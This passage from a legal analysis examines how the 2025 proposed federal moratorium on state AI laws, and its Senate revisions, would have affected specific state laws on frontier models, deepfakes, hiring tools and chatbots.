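
Suppose each city in a state has its own slow permit process for delivery robots that use AI to steer along sidewalks. The state replaces those processes with a single permit, issued within 30 days for $200, which is what an application costs to process. Carts that a person steers by remote control already need a permit that costs the same.

The new act regulates AI systems, because it bars anyone from running a robot without a permit, and it carries no criminal penalty. It meets (i) because it streamlines permitting and helps companies adopt the robots. It also meets (iii), because the fee reflects cost and the remote-controlled carts pay the same. But it may not meet (ii), because it requires an application and a fee, neither of which comes from federal law, and an act about AI robots is not generally applicable. The state could reply that (ii) covers only "substantive"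 requirements and that paperwork is procedural. That argument might save the application form, but (ii) explicitly mentions fees.

The literal reading would therefore put at risk the kind of law that (i) describes. Under that reading, (iii) would also make little sense, because it allows reasonable fees that (ii) would already have forbidden in any AI-specific state law. This is a good reason to prefer the third reading.

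The other law forbids businesses to mislead customers and lets the attorney general sue for civil penalties. A travel company's chatbot wrongly tells customers that their insurance covers floods, and the attorney general sues. If "regulating" has its narrow meaning, the suit needs no exception to go ahead. If it has the broad meaning, the law fails (i) but has a good case under (ii), because it would apply in the same way to a recorded phone message that made the same false statement. The law meets (iii) because a penalty for breaking the law is not a fee.

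The table assumes the broad meaning of "regulating".

| How a court reads branch (A) | Robot permit act | Ban on deceptive practices |
|---|---|---|
| A law needs all three conditions | Probably blocked at (ii) | Blocked at (i) |
| Any one condition is enough | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| A law needs (i) or (ii), and any fee must meet (iii) | Enforceable | Enforceable if the phone line is comparable |

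### Criminal penalties

Branch (B) avoids these problems with "and" because the word "or" separates it from branch (A). It exempts "any provision" whose violation carries a criminal penalty, so a state could defend its criminal provisions one at a time. Branch (A) is less precise because its test applies to a whole "law or regulation", and a general act could lose its exception because of one AI-specific section.

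Branch (A) does not specify what counts as the whole law when a legislature amends an older statute. Haykel asks whether a court considering the ELVIS Act would look only at the amendment or at Tennessee's entire publicity statute. A state would usually prefer that the court look at the entire statute, because the state could then present the new rule as closing a gap in a general law.

The words "to the extent that" leave a different uncertainty. Suppose the invented ban on deception makes deliberate lies a misdemeanor, while careless false statements bring only a civil penalty. There are at least three ways to read the exception:

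- The state can enforce the whole ban, because some violations of it are crimes.
- The state can act only against deliberate lies, but may either prosecute or bring a civil suit.
- The state can only prosecute.

The second reading fits the text best, because the test is whether the violation carries a criminal penalty, and "to the extent that" suggests that part of a provision can survive without the rest. But the third is plausible if the drafters wanted to protect only criminal enforcement. That reading would hurt states because, as Brody notes, they handle much fraud through civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower.

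These readings also affect how easily a state could have evaded the moratorium. Under the first reading, a legislature could have added a small criminal fine to each of its AI rules and the rules could still have been enforced through civil suits, whereas under the third the state would have had to prosecute every case.

The exception is easier to apply when a state puts its criminal and civil rules in separate provisions. Virginia's HB 2124 makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud and also lets the people depicted sue. Haykel treats the criminal part as exempt under the House-passed text and the civil part as possibly blocked.

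### What the Senate changed

In its June 5 text, the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, dropped the criminal-penalty exception. It also removed the comparable-functions test from condition (ii), while keeping it for fees, and exempted requirements imposed under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the text.

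A state could have defended an ordinary fraud statute as generally applicable. That was the clearest protection for a state criminal law, but it would not have covered a new crime of using AI to impersonate someone.

The June 5 text kept the "and" but gave common law as an example of a protected law, which made the literal reading much harder to defend. No body of common law has the primary purpose of helping companies deploy AI, so the example would never qualify if a law had to meet every condition. The drafters must have thought that a general law did not need to promote AI. This is only weak evidence about the House-passed text, because a different chamber wrote the June 5 draft two weeks later.

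Cruz then negotiated new wording with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect recording artists and children. Their June 29 amendment shortened the ban to five years. According to *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), it also rearranged the exceptions, probably to make clear that the fee condition applied both to general laws and to laws that promote AI. This change wrote the third reading of branch (A) into the text.

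The amendment named several kinds of general law, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity. But it protected them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on covered technology. Arnold and Bullock thought the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably fail this condition, because a law written in response to AI falls mostly on AI companies. The comma between the list and the condition suggested to them that the condition applied to every item, not only to the last one, common law.

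The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes the AFL-CIO, a labor federation, objecting that even long-standing common law would now have to pass the burden test. Arnold and Bullock's reading of the comma supports that objection, although they doubted that common law would often burden AI disproportionately.

Supporters saw less of a change. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list "clarifies what was already true" about general laws. It dismissed the fears about the burden test and predicted that states would instead stretch the exception to regulate AI under another name. That prediction may be fair, but it doesn't explain what the burden test would mean in court.

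This test differed in substance from the one in the House-passed text, which was whether a rule applied in the same manner to AI and to comparable systems. For example, a state might require every lender to give the exact reasons for refusing a loan. A program that follows a manager's written limits can do this easily, but a complex machine-learning model may not be able to. Because the rule is identical for both, it would have a good chance under the House test. Under the June 29 wording, the lender with the complex model could argue that the rule burdens AI disproportionately.

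The Senate never voted on this wording. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records that Cruz proposed the amendment on July 1 and that it was withdrawn the same day.

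## Which state laws would have been blocked

The House-passed text would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all of their rules for frontier AI developers and most of their rules for AI hiring tools and chatbots. Deepfake laws were more likely to remain enforceable, because many carry criminal penalties or regulate what people publish, regardless of the software they use.

Two documents from June 2025 discuss how the moratorium would have affected specific state laws. In a report for ARI, Haykel examined 16 enacted laws from five policy areas and rated six as likely to be voided, eight as possibly voided and two as unlikely to be voided. These are one analyst's judgments, and ARI chose the laws as case studies, so the totals do not show what share of all state AI laws was at risk. Haykel also gave each law a single rating for the House and Senate versions, although only the House version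 exempted criminal penalties. Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium, listed laws it would block but rarely argued from the text, so her summary is most informative where she admits doubt.

### Developers of frontier models

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as such an incident if it leads to death or injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according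 to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties. It normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Neither act was law when the House voted, but the moratorium covered "any law or regulation" without distinguishing old from new. If President Trump had signed it with the rest of H.R. 1 on July 4, 2025, the ban would have lasted until July 2035, and New York could not have enforced the RAISE Act for the act's first eight and a half years.

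States would most naturally have argued that these acts regulate companies, while the moratorium protected "artificial intelligence models". Condition (ii) of the rule of construction makes that argument very weak, because it lists "documentation" among the requirements a state might impose "on" AI models, and a model's developer has to write its documentation. The exceptions would not have helped either, because both acts rely on civil penalties, neither exists mainly to promote AI, and Bullock thought a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable.

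Supporters and opponents of the moratorium agreed that it would reach this group of laws. Haykel expected it to curb the RAISE bill. Frazier and Thierer cited the same bill to argue that a moratorium was needed, warning that reporting and audit costs would add up for smaller labs and startups. That concern applies less to the enacted version, which requires registration and safety frameworks only from companies with large revenues.

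A few parts of SB 53 would have been easier to defend. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, a rule more about employment than about models. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California could have argued that a model the company has never released has not "entered into interstate commerce". The Supreme Court gave this kind of argument some support in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), when it read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce". A developer would have answered that its staff and data centers are spread over several states, and it is uncertain which argument would have won.

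New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the moratorium, the state could still have opened its registration portal but could not have penalized a company that ignored it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the moratorium would have applied to it for the same reasons.

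### Deepfakes and likenesses

Criminal bans on deepfakes were the safest from the moratorium, because branch (B) exempts provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Cantwell and Haykel both accept this reading of the House-passed text.

Civil suits are harder to classify. Haykel thinks the moratorium might have blocked suits under Virginia's HB 2124 by people depicted in fraudulent synthetic content. But the exemption depends on whether violating a provision carries a criminal penalty, and Virginia can also prosecute the conduct these people would sue over. The phrase "to the extent that" is best read as letting the state respond to such a violation with either a prosecution or a civil case. On that reading, the suit would probably survive. It would fail only if the exemption protected prosecutions alone and a private suit counted as state enforcement.

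Washington's law on fabricated intimate images lets victims sue people who disclose them. Cantwell lists it as blocked but adds that a court might consider it "content-neutral", apparently meaning that it does not single out AI. Her doubt is well founded, because the law covers realistic images altered by hand as well as those made with AI, and ordinary photo-editing software is clearly a system with a comparable function. Washington could also have argued that it was regulating the disclosure of images, not AI.

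Victims would have kept some federal protection. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed three days before the House vote, makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not let victims sue the person who posted the images.

#### AI and its output

Wisconsin's AB 664 requires a label on paid political audio or video that contains synthetic media. Haykel rates it as possibly blocked, because a court might find that it regulates the output of AI rather than the technology itself. The exceptions offer little help, since the law applies only to AI-generated content and has no criminal penalty, so its survival would depend almost entirely on how a court interpreted the word "regulating".

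Wisconsin had the slightly stronger argument. A finished campaign ad is a recording, and nothing in the definitions makes a recording an AI model or system. A campaign must label a fake clip it airs, even if somebody else made it, but has no duty to label a fake speech it generates and never airs. The duty therefore comes from publishing the ad, not from operating the software. Congress has also used broader preemption language elsewhere. The federal law on employee benefits displaces state laws that "relate to" benefit plans, and a labeling requirement for AI-generated ads would much more plausibly "relate to" AI than regulate it.

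A challenger to AB 664 would have pointed to the moratorium's added words "limiting" and "restricting". The law requires a label when a campaign imitates a candidate with AI but not when it uses an actor, so it burdens the choice to use AI. Haykel notes that a broad reading of the moratorium would cover rules about outputs as well as rules about developers and applications.

The distinction would not have protected California's SB 942, which requires providers of generative AI to build disclosures into the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider can comply only by changing how its system works, so Haykel is right to give that law the higher rating of likely to be voided. California has since postponed the law from January to August 2026.

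Cantwell also lists election laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona that rely on lawsuits or civil penalties, but does not discuss whether they regulate AI or only its output. Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to publish, within 30 days of an election, a deepfake video intended to influence the vote. The moratorium would have left Texas free to prosecute people under that law, but it might have blocked Wisconsin's milder labeling rule.

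#### Voices

Haykel rates preemption of Tennessee's ELVIS Act as possible, because it is unclear whether a court would look at the amendment or the whole statute. Cantwell says laws on copied voices and likenesses "could be preempted" because they specifically mention AI, but Bullock points out that the ELVIS Act does not.

Under the House-passed text, Tennessee might not have needed to settle either point. Unauthorized use of someone's voice is both a misdemeanor and grounds for a lawsuit in Tennessee, so branch (B) would have protected at least the prosecutions and probably the lawsuits too. The Senate's June 5 text was a greater threat to the act because it had no criminal exemption. The rule against copying a voice would still have had a fair chance of surviving as a general law, since it covers imitation by any means. But the act also makes people liable for distributing software whose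 main purpose is to produce unauthorized likenesses, which is much closer to regulating AI.

### Hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 probably fits the moratorium's terms better than any other hiring law, although neither Haykel nor Cantwell discusses it. Employers that use an automated hiring tool must have it independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation.

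New York City's Local Law 144 defines automated hiring tools as computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issue a "simplified output". Section 43201 uses nearly the same words to define automated decision systems. The city's definition covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the moratorium's covers those that "materially influence or replace" human decisions, which is at least as broad. The moratorium also applies to any "political subdivision" of a state, which includes the city. Because the city's audit rule does not apply to employers who choose applicants without such tools, it is hard to see a good argument that the rule would have escaped the moratorium.

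Illinois's Video Interview Act of 2019 says that before an employer uses AI to evaluate a recorded interview, it must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and get consent. Haykel rates the act as likely to be voided by the moratorium because it limits how employers use AI.

Illinois's HB 3773 amends the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, or from using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. It also requires employers to give notice when AI plays a part in employment decisions.

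AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists Illinois's HB 3773 as in effect since January 1, 2026. Haykel rates it as likely to be voided, but doesn't consider the argument, also available to Tennessee, that a court should look at the whole amended statute. Illinois could have argued that the Human Rights Act, which HB 3773 amended, is a general law. That might have helped the ban on discrimination, which overlaps with rules for all employers, but it would not have helped the notice rule, because employers that don't use AI have no similar duty.

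Colorado's SB 24-205 would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Haykel and Cantwell expected the moratorium to block it, and the words "civil liability" and "documentation" in condition (ii) support that view. The law never took effect. Colorado delayed it from February to June 2026, and on April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked its enforcement after the AI company xAI sued, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

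Colorado Governor Jared Polis, who had supported the federal moratorium, signed SB 26-189 on May 14 to replace the state's AI Act. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and recordkeeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

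The moratorium would have applied equally to Colorado's narrower law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, the same phrase used in section 43201 of the moratorium. Businesses now want Colorado to read that phrase narrowly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's draft rules went beyond the statute. Under the moratorium, businesses would have wanted a broad reading, which would have exempted more of their tools from state law.

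Frazier and Thierer answered warnings about discrimination by arguing that civil rights law would still apply. They quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's view that existing state law covers AI. Federal law would certainly have remained in force. In May 2025, a judge let Derek Mobley's age discrimination case against Workday, which makes hiring software, proceed as a nationwide collective action under a 1967 federal law. Workday denies the claims.

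Even so, the moratorium would have removed some of the information that makes a discrimination suit practical, while leaving the right to sue largely intact. General discrimination law does not usually require notice that software scored an application, or a published audit of that software. Rejected applicants who never learn about the software have little reason to suspect it, and without a published audit it is hard to find out whether other applicants had the same experience.

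### Chatbots

Utah's SB 149, from 2024, required some businesses to tell customers they were dealing with generative AI, and others to say so when asked. Utah narrowed the law in 2025, so that most businesses must disclose this only when clearly asked, while licensed professionals must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. Haykel rates the original as likely to be voided, and the amendment does not change the result, because both versions place a duty on businesses for using an AI system.

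The law also bars a company from answering a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI. Losing that rule would have mattered less, as long as general consumer law survived, because a company is ordinarily responsible for what it tells customers.

Some newer state laws regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The moratorium would have blocked New York's law because that law sets requirements for how an AI system behaves and a state official enforces it.

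California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires safeguards against suicidal content. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. But the law lets injured people sue to enforce it. If a private suit is not enforcement by a "State", those lawsuits could have continued, even though SB 243 regulates AI as plainly as New York's law does.

Colorado has since passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, and is now writing rules for it. The House-passed text had no exception for child safety, so it would have applied in the same way to a law that protected only minors.

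Families could probably still have brought ordinary negligence and product liability claims. Megan Garcia made such claims against Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, and the day before the House vote, a federal judge let most of them proceed. These suits can compensate a family after a death but do not directly require a company to adopt a suicide protocol beforehand.

The table gives the most probable result for each law under the House-passed text. A dash means that Haykel gave no rating.

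| Law | Haykel's rating | Deciding words | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | — | "artificial intelligence models" | Blocked |
| California SB 53 | — | "artificial intelligence models"; "entered into interstate commerce" | Mostly blocked |
| Virginia HB 2124, criminal part | Exempt | "criminal penalty" | Enforceable |
| Virginia HB 2124, civil part | Possible | "to the extent that" | Probably enforceable |
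| Washington intimate-image law | — | "regulating"; "generally applicable" | Probably enforceable |
| Wisconsin AB 664 | Possible | "regulating" | Close, leaning enforceable |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Possible | "criminal penalty" | Probably enforceable |
| New York City Local Law 144 | — | "automated decision systems" | Blocked |
| Illinois Video Interview Act | Likely | "limiting, restricting" | Blocked |
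| Illinois HB 3773 | Likely | "in the same manner" | Notice rule blocked; discrimination ban uncertain |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Likely | "civil liability" | Blocked |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | — | "materially influence" | Blocked |
| Utah SB 149 | Likely | "artificial intelligence systems" | Disclosure rules blocked |
| New York companion law | — | "artificial intelligence systems" | Blocked |
| California SB 243 | — | "enforce" | Depends on whether private suits count |
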